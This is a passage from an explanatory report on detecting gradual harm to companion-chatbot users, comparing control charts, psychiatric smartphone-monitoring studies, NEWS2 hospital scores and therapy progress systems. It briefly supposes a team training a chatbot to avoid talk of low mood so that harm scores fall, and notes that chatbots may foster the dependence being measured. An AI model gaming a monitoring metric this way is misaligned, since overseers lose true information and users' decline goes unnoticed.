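*n* / (*n* + *v*)

Here *v* is the week-to-week variance within one person divided by the variance between people. If *v* is 1 and the average user has six sessions a week, a new user who has twelve in the first week gets a blended baseline of nine. After four weeks at twelve, the personal mean has a weight of 80% and the baseline is 10.8. If twelve sessions a week was already a sign of trouble, the monitor has about a month to detect it before the baseline makes it look nearly normal.

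Schat, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting the Onset of Depression With Limited Baseline Data Only*, recommend at least 50 days of personal data for an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA). They also used simulations to test two ways of setting a baseline with seven or fewer days. One used only the person's own days, while the other combined them with older data from healthy people. Overall accuracy was similar, but the combined baseline was more sensitive to real changes. They therefore recommend it mainly when the response is easy and harmless, such as a gentle question.

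A chatbot service would find it harder to assemble a healthy comparison group. An average across its users would include people the chatbot may already have harmed, and heavy users contribute most of the data. The service could build the population baseline from users whose questionnaires show that they are well, counting each person once.

The athlete passport also has advantages that a companion AI monitor lacks. *Metabolomics for Athlete Monitoring* attributes the passport's usefulness to validated measures, fixed procedures and expert review, and warns against applying it directly to other fields. A count of emotional conversations is harder to standardise than a haemoglobin test, which laboratories in every country can run the same way, because the count depends on a classifier that may change from one month to the next.

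Blending a user's data with other people's can also help in situations the user's own record doesn't cover. *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (2026) describes a system that relies more on other people's data when a user enters a phase it has no examples of from that user. At the first such transition, about 70% of the examples it retrieved came from other people. A companion AI monitor could do the same for a user's first holiday or exam period.

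Most services could sensibly start with a short questionnaire at sign-up, a blended baseline for the first two months, and a mainly personal baseline after that. The questionnaire matters most for people who are already unwell when they sign up, because usage records alone can't show this.

### Adjusting for weekends and life events

Many people use a chatbot differently at weekends, and most feel worse on days when something bad happens. Schreuder and colleagues tested whether a detector works better if it accounts for weekends and bad events. They simulated daily ratings of negative mood for 300 baseline days and 10,000 days of monitoring. Bad events happened on a fifth or a third of days and raised negative mood by 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations. Weekends lowered it by 0.15 to 0.65. In some versions, a simulated risk of depression also raised negative mood suddenly at the start of monitoring,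 by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

They compared three versions of the EWMA. The standard version ignored context. The "z-method" calculated a separate mean and standard deviation for each of four kinds of day, such as a weekday with a bad event. The "modelling method" used a regression to predict each day's mood from events and weekends, and monitored the difference between actual and predicted mood.

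With adjustment for context, alarms for real changes came 1 to 13 observations earlier using the modelling method and up to 16 earlier using the z-method. All three versions had a similar average run length when there was no depression. Adjustment helped most when events had strong effects and the depression effect was small. For a depression effect of half a standard deviation and strong context effects, the adjusted versions were faster in 60% to 62% of simulations. For an effect of 1.5 standard deviations, this fell to between 52% and 55%, because a change that large is easy to detect even without adjustment.

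The results depended on knowing when bad events had happened. Schreuder and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10%, 20% or 30% of days, and false alarms came earlier as the errors increased. A chatbot service would make some of these errors too, because it would have to infer events from conversations or ask about them. The simulation also gave the detectors almost ten months of baseline data, assumed that depression begins suddenly, and had no missing days or effects that lasted into the next day. Sixteen days is therefore closer to a best case than to what a companion AI should be expected to achieve.

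Schreuder and colleagues also applied the three versions to real data from a man with a history of depression. He rated his mood up to ten times a day for almost eight months while he reduced his antidepressants, and he relapsed around day 127. For most of the 12 feelings they monitored, the three versions raised alarms at about the same time. The z-method raised an alarm for "suspicious" 25 days earlier than the standard version, and only the z-method detected a change in "lonely".

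The loneliness result arose because the man's loneliness varied less on weekdays with bad events. Its baseline variance was 0.07 on those days, compared with 0.27 overall, so the z-method treated the same rise as about twice as large on those days. But the baseline lasted only about six weeks, and the method divided it into four kinds of day, so the low variance could easily be a coincidence. The additional alarms were also brief. One patient's data can show that the method might help, but not how often it would. Studies of groups of patients give better evidence of how well these detectors work.

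For companion AI, weekends are easier to adjust for than life events, because their dates are always known. Weekly totals also handle weekends automatically, although they make detection slower. Hanne had no breakup in her baseline, so neither method could estimate how she normally reacts to one. Adjusting for the breakup until week 26 would also hide the decline the monitor was supposed to find. It would be safer to wait a fixed period, such as four weeks, after a major event before treating a rise in low mood as a possible lasting change. Suicidal statements would still need an immediate answer.

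### Missing days and days that resemble each other

A day without messages is a true zero for the number of sessions, but it is missing data for low mood in the text, because the user may have felt terrible and told nobody.

During a short gap in a user's messages, it's better to carry the last EWMA value forward than to restart the average at its target value. JMP's *Statistical Details for the EWMA Control Chart Platform* (2026) includes an option to restart after an empty period. But if a user's low-mood score is one standard deviation above baseline and she skips every seventh day, the average reaches only 0.47 before each restart and, without noise, never crosses the limit. After several weeks without messages, the old value is weak evidence of the user's present state, and the record should show that state as unknown.

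Fewer observations also make the result less reliable. *Recurrence of depression can be foreseen by monitoring mental states* reports that EWMA settings mattered little in patients, but that using fewer observations per day did matter. A user who writes twice a week may not provide enough text for a daily chart. Gaps can also be related to the harm itself, since people may stop writing when they feel worst, or when they feel better and no longer need to.

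Most of these calculations assume that each day is independent of the one before, but a bad day often follows another. Bourazas shows that a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive observations reduces a CUSUM's average run length from a nominal 200 to 38, so false alarms come about five times as often.

When people rate their mood several times a day, researchers often monitor the daily average, which reduces the correlation between successive values. *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence* used daily averages with a 28-day personal baseline. Chatbot use may still be similar from one day to the next, so a builder should measure the correlation in the service's own data. If it is high, Bourazas recommends predicting each value from the previous one and monitoring the prediction errors. This restores the intended false-alarm rate but weakens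 the signal: with a correlation of 0.5, a lasting rise of one standard deviation in the original values appears as a rise of only about 0.58 standard deviations in the errors. Alternatively, the builder can keep monitoring the original values and set a higher threshold using simulations with the same correlation.

### When the product changes

Suppose a chatbot update raises every user's daily use by 0.8 standard deviations. Without noise, the EWMA would flag all of them on day 12.

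Conversations can also change because the chatbot's behavior changes. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) audited a companion chatbot over four weeks and found that it gradually asked users fewer probing questions. The mix of users' vulnerable states did not detectably change, so the trend seemed to come from the chatbot. A monitor that counts personal disclosures might record a fall because the chatbot was asking for them less often.

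The simplest correction is to subtract the typical user's change in *z* since the update from each person's *z*. If Hanne's *z* rises by 1.0 while the typical user's rises by 0.8, only the remaining 0.2 suggests a change particular to her. The comparison should include only people who received the same version, because companies often release updates gradually. The same subtraction can also correct for school holidays and other events that affect many people at once.

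But subtracting the common change would hide harm that an update does to everyone. The company should plot the common change separately and investigate it as a possible fault in the product. A gradual release makes this easier, especially if the company chooses at random who gets the update first. For a few weeks, the people still using the old version show what would have happened without the update.

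## What smartphone monitoring in psychiatry has achieved

Psychiatric researchers have already tried change detectors on groups of patients, using data from phones and wearable devices. Using such data to measure a person's behaviour and state is called digital phenotyping. A background app records steps, location, screen use or sleep without any effort from the patient (passive sensing). Many apps also ask patients how they feel (self-report).

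Smartphone monitoring in psychiatry is the closest tested precedent for a companion AI monitor. Researchers follow each patient for months, compare the patient's behaviour with their own past behaviour, and check the alarms against relapses that clinicians have confirmed. Studies of chatbot users have yet to combine all three methods, and even the psychiatric studies that do have had modest results so far.

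### Forty relapses in Madrid

Salom, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Phenotyping of Behavioral Instability*, monitored 92 adults from two psychiatric centres in Madrid for about four months on average. The patients had bipolar disorder, a personality disorder, an addiction or a combination. A relapse was an event the treating team entered in the health record, such as a hospital admission, a return to drug use or self-harm. The analysis included 40 relapses from only 21 patients.

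The detector worked in three steps:

1. It described each day as a mixture of eight typical kinds of day for that patient, based on sleep, activity, phone use and presence at work.
2. Bayesian online change-point detection, the method of Adams and MacKay, estimated the probability that the pattern of days had just changed.
3. If this probability exceeded a threshold, the detector raised an alarm. The alarm counted as correct if a relapse followed within seven days.

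The best version detected 40% of relapses at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 61% at a rate of 10%. At the 5% rate, the average warning time was 3.4 days.

These false-positive rates are per day, but a company judging a monitor would usually want to know how many people it wrongly flags. If a monitor raises an alarm on 5% of ordinary days, each patient triggers a false alarm about every three weeks. The stricter setting produced about 600 alarms, or six to seven per patient. Only 2.6% of them were correct, so there were about 37 false alarms for each real one. Salom and colleagues say the system isn't ready for clinical use.

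Judging by the numbers of alarms and relapses, sensitivity also appears to be calculated per relapse and the false-positive rate per day. This makes sensitivity look better than it is, because one alarm at any time in the week before a relapse counts as a detection. If alarms occurred on a random 5% of days, 30% of seven-day windows would contain at least one (1 − 0.95⁷), and at 10% of days, 52% would. Real alarms tend to cluster and so fall in fewer windows, which means 30% and 52% are probably slightly too high as baselines. Still, sensitivities of 40% and 61% are less impressive compared with those baselines than with the false-positive rates of 5% and 10%.

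The figures are also biased upward because the researchers tried many combinations of data sources and settings, kept the one that did best on the 40 relapses, and reported its score on the same 40. Suppose that 100 versions of a detector would each catch 30% of relapses in the long run. On any 40 relapses they would catch 12 on average, but some would catch more by chance. If their results varied independently, the best of the 100 would catch about 19, or 48%. On the next 40 relapses it would probably fall back to about 12. Real versions share data, so their results vary together to some extent. This makes the effect smaller, but nobody can tell how much smaller without testing on new patients. Salom and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for a test on an independent sample.

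Their confidence interval for the 40%, from 37% to 44%, leaves out this uncertainty because it measures only how much the result varied across ten runs of the same partly random algorithm on the same data. An ordinary interval for 16 relapses caught out of 40 would run from about 26% to 55%.

The researchers also tested each signal alone. The last column gives the area under the curve (AUC), which summarises sensitivity and false positives across all thresholds. Normally, 0.5 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect detection.

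| Signal | Data available | AUC alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sport that day, yes or no | 99.8% | 0.788 |
| Weekend or weekday | 99.8% | 0.768 |
| Sleep | 52.6% | 0.671 |
| Time walking, running and in vehicles | 65.1% | 0.660 |
| Presence at work | 38.4% | 0.635 |
| Time using the phone | 75.4% | 0.605 |
| Presence at home | 38.4% | 0.572 |
| Steps | 77.0% | 0.534 |
| Distance travelled | 23.0% | 0.505 |
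| Phone unlocks | 70.8% | 0.477 |

The weekend indicator contains no information about anyone's behaviour, yet it scored higher than sleep. The seven-day window probably explains this, because every week includes a switch from weekday to weekend, and a detector that reacts to the switch will raise an alarm in the week before any relapse. Salom and colleagues dropped the indicator because presence at work supplied much the same information. But they kept presence at work in the final version, so some of that version's AUC of 0.83 may also come from the weekly rhythm.

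The detector did best when it used only the latest day's probability of a change, without accumulating evidence from earlier days. That setting suits an abrupt disruption a few days before a crisis, but it is little help with someone like Hanne, whose life changed over four months.

### A year of location data in Dresden

*Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis* (Guth, Bittendorf and colleagues, 2026) covered fewer patients but had a much better record of when they became ill. It analysed a year of phone data from 28 people with bipolar disorder. A psychologist interviewed each patient every two weeks about the previous fortnight, which let the researchers label individual days as healthy, depressed or manic. The project completed 97% of these interviews. The data covered 10,213 days and included 26 depressive episodes and 20 manic or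 milder, hypomanic ones.

Software grouped the location data into places where the patient had stayed for a while. The researchers calculated three daily measures: how many places the patient visited, how often they moved between them, and the median time they spent at each. They monitored these measures with an exponentially weighted moving average and a 28-day personal baseline. The baseline began only after an interview had confirmed that the patient was well, so the researchers had a record of each patient in good health, which a chatbot service lacks for its users.

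The researchers had decided that a clinically useful detector should catch at least half of the episodes (50% sensitivity) and raise no alarm on 95% of healthy days (95% specificity). None of the three measures achieved this, and none exceeded 70% on both sensitivity and specificity. The researchers had also adjusted the detector's settings to get the best result on the same data they used to test it. This inflates a detector's measured performance, so the failure is more convincing than it would have been with fixed settings.

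Some of the patterns made sense, such as patients moving between places less and staying longer at each in the second week before a depressive episode. But the researchers had tested many combinations of measure and phase, and after they corrected for this, only two of six results remained statistically significant. Both concerned patients who were already ill. The article includes two patients' charts, in which time per place seems to follow their illness closely. Guth and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these charts because they illustrate the idea best, and that the full set is more ambiguous. Anyone judging a commercial monitor should likewise ask to see the full set of charts.

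The same patients had rated their mood every day. In an earlier analysis, *Predicting depressive and manic episodes in patients with bipolar disorder*, Ludwig, Bittendorf and colleagues applied control charts to passive data on activity, communication and sleep. According to Guth and colleagues' summary, self-rated mood was a better indicator of current episodes than the passive data. Predicting an episode before it began remained difficult. Personalised limits did no better than established clinical cut-off scores, so a personal baseline may not always improve a detector.

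### Asking people how they feel

The longest warnings came from a study that relied entirely on self-report. In *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, 41 people who had recovered from depression rated their restlessness on their phones five times a day for four months while coming off antidepressants. Depressive symptoms returned in 22 of them. The control chart detected a rise in restlessness in 15 of the 22 (68%), and in 10 of those 15 the rise came at least a month before the symptoms returned. The chart also detected a rise in 5 of the 19 people who stayed well, for a specificity of 74%.

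Here the percentages count people, as a companion AI monitor's should. The researchers also avoided the main problem of the Madrid study. They took the idea from an earlier pilot with seven patients and published their analysis plan in advance, so they couldn't choose a question afterwards to fit the data. They counted a recurrence only if a reliable rise in symptoms lasted three weeks or led to a change in treatment, and three raters had to agree that it mattered.

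Results would probably be worse elsewhere. More than half of the participants relapsed, which partly explains why 75% of the people with an alarm got worse. Stopping medication may itself have caused some of the restlessness. The analysis also left out 28 of the 69 people who joined, some because they had answered too few questions. Those who remained had answered a median of 540 short questionnaires, which few chatbot users would do.

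The first month may have been an unusual baseline as well. In 11 of the 19 people who stayed well, restlessness later fell significantly below its starting level. Perhaps they were uneasy about stopping their medication and then relaxed. A baseline from an anxious month would make a later rise harder to detect.

Passive sensing can perform about as well as self-report. In *Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder*, Halabi, Alda and colleagues (2026) followed 178 patients who wore a ring that measured activity and sleep. For the 43 who had at least one period of hypomanic symptoms, ring data distinguished those periods from healthy ones with an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.93 for daily self-ratings. Daily sleep measures alone also reached 0.91.

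That is a much better result for passive data than the one from Dresden, but the task was easier. The software classified the same seven days in which the symptoms occurred, so it detected episodes in progress rather than predicting them. Its accuracy was measured against a weekly questionnaire that patients filled in themselves. Halabi and colleagues want passive monitoring for patients who don't notice that they are becoming manic. They cite research in which fewer than a quarter of patients recognised ever having had a manic or hypomanic episode, while more than 80% recognised past depression. But a patient who doesn't notice symptoms may also leave them off the questionnaire, and a correct detection would then count as a false alarm.

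The choice between the two methods probably depends on the harm. Loneliness is a feeling, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask. Someone losing control of their chatbot use may be slower to admit it, and usage records could then reveal something their answers don't.

### Unusual behaviour before psychotic relapse

Schizophrenia researchers often look for anomalies, meaning readings that differ sharply from the same person's recent data. Cohen, Naslund and colleagues (2023), in *Relapse prediction in schizophrenia with smartphone digital phenotyping during COVID-19*, followed 76 patients and 56 healthy people in Boston, Bangalore and Bhopal. Twenty patients relapsed. Anomalies were 2.12 times as frequent in the month before a relapse as at other times.

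This is evidence of a real link, but an anomaly isn't a useful alarm. Of 188 anomalies, only 13 (6.9%) came in the month before a relapse. About 3.4% of all readings came from those months, so random alarms would have been correct about half as often. Nine of those 13 anomalies were in Boston. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in performance between the sites, but with so few relapses they could easily have missed a real difference.

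The study's sensitivity was 0.6%, meaning that 13 of roughly 2,100 readings from the months before relapse were anomalous. *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring*, a review, takes this as a sign that such models need more data. But the figure depends heavily on the unit of counting. Each relapse had about 90 such readings, so a detector that gave one clear warning a month before each relapse, and no others, would score about 1%. *Anomaly detection to predict relapse risk in schizophrenia* (Henson, D'Mello and colleagues, 2021) reported a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 75%. The gap between the two sensitivities probably has more to do with counting than with the quality of the detectors, so a buyer who is offered either number should ask what it is a percentage of.

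Cohen and colleagues were also missing much of their data, receiving 57% of the passive data they expected and 28.5% of the survey answers. Their software treated data completeness as a signal, so it could register an anomaly just because a phone had stopped reporting.

Sleep may be the most informative part of the day. Yan, Speed and Taylor (2025), in *Relapse prediction using wearable data through convolutional autoencoders and clustering*, analysed movement and heart data from ten patients with psychotic disorders. Their software achieved an AUC of 0.63 with sleep data and 0.53 with data from waking hours. Even the sleep figure is low, and ten patients are very few. But sleep was also among the core signals in the Madrid detector and accounted for most of the result from the ring.

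### Critical slowing down

Most detectors look for a change in someone's average. Critical slowing down is the idea that a person's fluctuations change before the average suddenly shifts. Cui, Olthof and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology*, explain it with a ball in a valley. When the valley is deep, the ball soon rolls back after a push. As the valley becomes shallower, the same push moves the ball further and it takes longer to return. Eventually the valley disappears and the ball rolls into the next one, which might represent depression.

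A simple model shows what this would look like in daily mood ratings, measured as distances from the person's usual mood:

mood tomorrow = *r* × mood today + the effect of new events

The number *r* is the autocorrelation, the correlation between one day's value and the next day's. As the valley becomes shallower, *r* approaches 1. People then take longer to recover from bad days, and the variance rises even if their lives are no more eventful than before.

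| Autocorrelation *r* | Days until half the effect of an event has faded | Variance, compared with *r* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 times |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 times |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 times |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 times |

If this worked in patients, it would be very valuable, because a monitor could give a warning while the person's average mood still looked normal. The best-known example is the man coming off antidepressants whose mood ratings Schreuder and colleagues also used. He provided 829 usable sets of ratings before he relapsed. Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues (2024) note in *Monitoring resilience in bursts* that a mood record is long and detailed enough to show the effect only in exceptional cases.

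Larger studies have been less encouraging. Cui and colleagues report that early work found the expected signals, but that later work found they had weak predictive power and appeared in different variables for different people. Ludwig, Reinhard and Mühlbauer (2024), in *Limited evidence of autocorrelation signaling upcoming affective episodes*, looked for the effect in 12 months of electronic diaries from bipolar patients and found only limited evidence of it.

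*Investigating behavioral inertia in passively sensed smartphone parameters to differentiate affective episodes* (Langner, Bittendorf and colleagues, 2026) examined passive smartphone data from the Dresden project. Autocorrelation in activity and communication increased during depressive episodes, especially in their later weeks, which is too late for an early warning. It changed inconsistently during manic episodes. Ordinary 14-day averages showed both kinds of episode more clearly, with less activity in depression and more in mania.

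Cui and colleagues think that unsuitable methods may explain some of the failures. The theory applies only if the person starts from one stable state that gradually loses its stability, if researchers measure close to the shift, and if they measure the variables that are becoming unstable. It doesn't apply to someone whose moods already alternate rapidly. This defence of the theory is fair, but it is less helpful to a builder, who can't tell beforehand which users meet these conditions.

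The method is poorly suited to chat records. If harm builds up steadily without a tipping point, the theory predicts no warning. Autocorrelation is also hard to estimate from short records. With 14 daily values and a true autocorrelation of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.23, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 could easily be noise. Hanne's six months provide 26 weekly values, hardly enough for one estimate, let alone a trend.

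A rise in variance can be misleading, because counts usually vary more when they are higher. Someone who goes from four sessions a week to twelve will have more variable weeks even if nothing has become unstable.

Delecroix and colleagues suggest reducing the burden of measurement by measuring intensively for short periods with long gaps between them. In their simulations, this schedule often revealed a loss of stability, but each simulated record still contained 1,000 measurements. A companion AI service could reasonably leave testing for critical slowing down to researchers for now.

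### WARN-D and the wider evidence

The WARN-D project in the Netherlands may give a better answer for people who aren't psychiatric patients. *Building an Early Warning System for Depression* (Fried, Proppert and Rieble, 2023) describes a plan to follow about 2,000 students for two years. After a long initial survey, the students wear a smartwatch and answer questions on their phones four times a day for three months, then complete a survey every three months. The project excludes people who are at least moderately depressed, so most participants should start out reasonably healthy.

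Fried and colleagues compare their aim to weather forecasting. Forecasters don't predict a thunderstorm by counting earlier thunderstorms, and symptoms may likewise not be the best predictors of depression. The restlessness study is some evidence against this view, since a single uncomfortable feeling gave weeks of warning. However, its participants had all been depressed before.

WARN-D does not seem to have published its main result yet, on whether the data can predict who becomes depressed. Among its other results, *Using wearable data to detect depression severity across clinical and non-clinical samples* estimates the severity of depression from the first two weeks of smartwatch data, and *Optimizing the frequency of ecological momentary assessments using signal processing* examines how often researchers need to ask about mood. Both are useful groundwork, but neither tests early warning.

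*Digital phenotyping and digital monitoring technologies for relapse detection in mental health* (Dormechele, Addo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 studies with about 12,000 participants, 7,884 of them from a single study. Twenty of the studies were randomised trials, and many tested treatments such as supportive text messages or therapy apps. These treatments generally had positive results, while the results for wearables and prediction algorithms were mixed. The review can't provide a typical sensitivity for relapse detection because the studies differed too much for their numbers to be combined, and many tested only whether monitoring was feasible. Its search ended in December 2024, before the newer Madrid and Dresden studies.

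*Biomarkers for Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders* (Ricci, Sarni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research up to March 2026 on blood tests and brain measurements as well as phone data. It found no single marker accurate enough for routine use.

### What carries over to chat records

To check its alarms, the Dresden project had the psychologist interview all participants every fortnight, whatever their phones showed, and so found the episodes that the detector had missed. This method would also suit a chatbot service, which could send monthly questionnaires to flagged and unflagged users alike to find the cases its own detector missed.

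Companion AI services could also adapt psychiatry's repeated questions in a lighter form, asking consenting users one or two questions a few times a week, such as how lonely or restless they feel. A separate screen would be a better place for these questions than the chat. In the 981-person trial, daily personal prompts increased people's preference for discussing personal issues with an AI, so a chatbot that keeps asking about feelings might contribute to the change it is meant to measure.

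Conversation text falls between passive sensing and self-report. Like a diary, it can contain direct statements about how someone feels. But users choose when and what to write, so the success of scheduled questions is weak evidence that unprompted text will work as well.

Sleep is a promising signal, but chat records measure it badly. A message at 3 a.m. shows that Hanne is awake, but she may also be awake on nights when she sends none. In the Madrid study, the app distinguished a day without steps from a day without data by checking whether the phone was still sending anything. A chat service can't make a similar check once a user has closed its app.

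Other differences are harder to overcome. The Dresden patients had a diagnosed illness and at least three episodes in the previous five years, and together they had 46 more in the year of the study. Ordinary chatbot users will come to harm much less often, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. Doctors also know how to recognise and date a relapse, whereas dependence on a chatbot has no agreed diagnosis and may grow without a clear beginning.

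A companion chatbot may contribute to the harm being monitored, and its replies shape the text used to detect that harm. This problem didn't arise in the psychiatric studies, because a phone's motion sensor doesn't affect how its owner sleeps. Their detectors therefore include no method for separating the measuring instrument from a possible cause of harm.

The patients had also agreed to be monitored. In Madrid, researchers explained the app to each patient and obtained written consent, and the Dresden project paid participants €35 a month. Many of these patients had a treatment team that knew their history and could have interpreted an alarm. A chatbot company usually doesn't have its users' explicit agreement to be monitored or a clinician who knows them.

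## Combining signals into a score and tying responses to it

By week 18, seven of the ten rows in Hanne's weekly table have changed. A monitor has to turn those rows into one decision about how to respond. Hospital staff make similar decisions several times a day, often with an early-warning score. They add up points for several measurements, and each level of the total has a set response.

### How NEWS2 works

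NEWS2 is the second version of the National Early Warning Score, which most British hospitals use to notice when an adult patient is getting sicker. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) explains how it works. A nurse takes six measurements that hospitals already record routinely, and notes whether the patient needs extra oxygen. The further a result is from normal, the more points it earns. The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 1* (2017) sets the ranges, which for most patients are:

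| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation of the blood | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
| Extra oxygen | No | – | Yes | – |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
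| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused, or not fully awake |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

The total determines who comes, how urgently, and how soon the nurse measures again. The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) lists the responses:

| Total | Next measurements | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least every 12 hours | Routine monitoring |
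| 1–4 | At least every 4–6 hours | A nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to do more |
| 3 for one measurement | At least hourly | The medical team reviews the patient |
| 5–6 | At least hourly | Urgent assessment by someone skilled in acute illness |
| 7 or more | Continuous | Emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills |

A patient might breathe 22 times a minute and have an oxygen saturation of 95% on ordinary air, a blood pressure of 108, a pulse of 96 and a temperature of 38.4 °C. None of these values is alarming alone, but together they score 6 points, which calls for an urgent assessment. Under the rule about a single 3, a patient who suddenly becomes confused but is otherwise normal also needs a doctor, despite a total of only 3. Staff can call for help whatever the total, because the College treats the score as an aid to clinical judgement.

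NEWS2 has two limitations that matter more for slow harm than for acute illness. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* points out that it relies on average normal ranges, although normal varies between people, and that it ignores trends. The first limitation has already caused problems in hospitals. Some patients with chronic lung disease should have an oxygen saturation of 88–92%, but the original score gave such a patient 3 points for low saturation and 2 for extra oxygen, enough for an urgent alert even when the level was right for that person. Doctors worried that colleagues would give these patients dangerously high amounts of oxygen just to lower the score, so NEWS2 has a second oxygen scale for them.

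A chatbot company could make the same kind of mistake. If managers rewarded a team for reducing the number of high-scoring users, the team might train the chatbot to avoid talk of low mood. Scores would then fall without the users feeling any better.

### How well hospital scores predict

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 admissions to seven American hospital campuses. In 4.6% of admissions the patient deteriorated, meaning they went from a ward to intensive care or died on the ward. NEWS and NEWS2 were statistically indistinguishable, with an AUC of about 0.83. The table compares the original NEWS with two commercial scores that use machine learning to derive their weights from past cases. The fourth column is calculated from the study's counts.

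| Score and threshold | Admissions with an alert | Deteriorating patients caught | Share of alerted patients who deteriorated | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS, 5 | 31.8% | 84.2% | 12% | 31 hours |
| eCART, 94 | 20.3% | 83.8% | 19% | 22 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 41 | 33.5% | 82.0% | 11% | 31 hours |
| NEWS, 7 | 14.2% | 67.3% | 22% | 8 hours |
| eCART, 97 | 12.9% | 76.1% | 27% | 11 hours |
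| Epic Deterioration Index, 54 | 10.5% | 53.7% | 24% | 1 hour |

At the urgent threshold of 5, NEWS flagged 84% of the patients who deteriorated, but it flagged nearly a third of all admissions, and about seven in eight of those flagged did not deteriorate. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore them. As in the psychiatric studies, the results depend heavily on the unit of counting. For the 84% figure, a patient counted as flagged if the score reached 5 at any time before the event. When each reading was counted separately and deterioration had to follow within 24 hours, sensitivity was 52% and positive predictive value was 9.5%.

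The outcome was not fully independent of the scores either. Doctors decide who goes to intensive care, and a high score may influence them.

A score can also predict well without improving outcomes. After more than a decade of use, there is much stronger evidence that NEWS identifies sick patients than that it prevents deaths. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, reviewed 20 studies that compared care with and without either version. Across the eleven that reported deaths in a usable form, the odds of dying in hospital were 21% lower with the score. But the reviewers have low certainty in this result, because 17 of the 20 studies compared a hospital before and after it adopted the score, and other things may have improved over the same period. Only one study was a randomised trial.

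### Why hospitals still add up points

eCART shows that machine learning can clearly beat simple addition. It caught almost as many patients as NEWS at the lower threshold while alerting staff to 41,540 fewer. Some of its developers took part in the comparison, so a test by outsiders would be welcome, but the difference is large.

Other machine-learned scores did no better than NEWS. The Epic index had an AUC of 0.808, and a third commercial score, the Rothman Index, practically tied with NEWS at 0.828. In *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) tried three standard methods on records from one English hospital, and all three did worse than NEWS2. They did better with a survival model, which updates a patient's risk as new observations arrive. It included laboratory results and each vital sign's trend over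 the past 12 hours, so it could distinguish a patient whose breathing was always fast from one whose breathing had just become fast. Its red alerts were right 60% of the time, compared with 16% for NEWS2 alerts at 7 or more. The researchers had set the red threshold high to limit false alarms. At a much lower threshold, the model performed about as well as NEWS2, so the choice of threshold may explain some of the gap.

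Machine learning also needs many confirmed outcomes. Edelson and colleagues had 16,693 deteriorations to test with, while a new companion AI monitor would start with no confirmed cases of dependence. An algorithm trained on a few dozen cases can easily pick up coincidences instead of real patterns. Point values chosen by experts are crude and may be wrong, but they don't depend on chance patterns in a small dataset.

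Hospitals also had a more practical reason to want a shared score, because before NEWS each had its own and staff who changed jobs had to learn a new one. Bryan Williams, who led the development of NEWS, writes in the Royal College of Physicians' report that designing a score was easier than persuading people to give up their own. A nurse can work out the NEWS total on paper and see at once which measurement raised it. A chatbot service can calculate its score automatically, but it would still benefit from one it can explain, since a user who receives a message about her habits will want to know why.

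Adding points works properly only when each signal adds new evidence. Suppose 1% of users are coming to harm, and two signals are each three times as common among them as among everyone else. If the signals occur independently within each group, a user with both has a risk of about 8%. If the second signal always accompanies the first, the risk is only about 3%, but the user gets the same number of points. Hanne's sessions, minutes and late-night use overlap in this way.

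### Comparing a patient with an expected recovery

Psychotherapy is a closer precedent than hospital care, where patients can deteriorate within hours. Therapy clients change over weeks, and the main measure is how they say they feel.

Lambert (2015), in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System*, describes the best-known monitoring system, which he helped create and whose distributor he partly owns. Before each session, clients spend about five minutes on the Outcome Questionnaire-45 (OQ-45), which asks about symptoms, relationships, work and well-being over the past week. Total scores range from 0 to 180, and higher is worse. The average is about 45 for people not in treatment and 81 for outpatients, and a change of 14 points counts as reliable.

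Advanced systems of this kind compare each new score with an expected recovery curve:

1. Researchers group earlier patients by how severe their symptoms were at the start.
2. For each group, they estimate the usual course of the scores and the range around it.
3. The software marks a new patient as "not on track" when a score is significantly worse than that range.
4. The therapist sees the alert and looks for the reason.

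For the last step, the OQ system includes a 40-item questionnaire about the client's relationship with the therapist, motivation, social support and recent life events, with suggested remedies for each. Clients complete it only after an alert.

An expected curve can catch someone whom a fixed baseline would miss, such as a client who is no worse than at the start but should have improved by now. It also suits Hanne's case, because most people recover from a breakup. In an invented example, nine in ten users score no higher than 53 on the loneliness questionnaire three weeks after a breakup, 51 after seven weeks and 49 after eleven. Hanne scored 49, 53 and 54 at those times, so her first score was within the normal range for someone newly single, her second was 2 points above it and her third was 5 points above. Building such curves would first require data, preferably from people who don't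 use the chatbot, since it may already have harmed some of its users.

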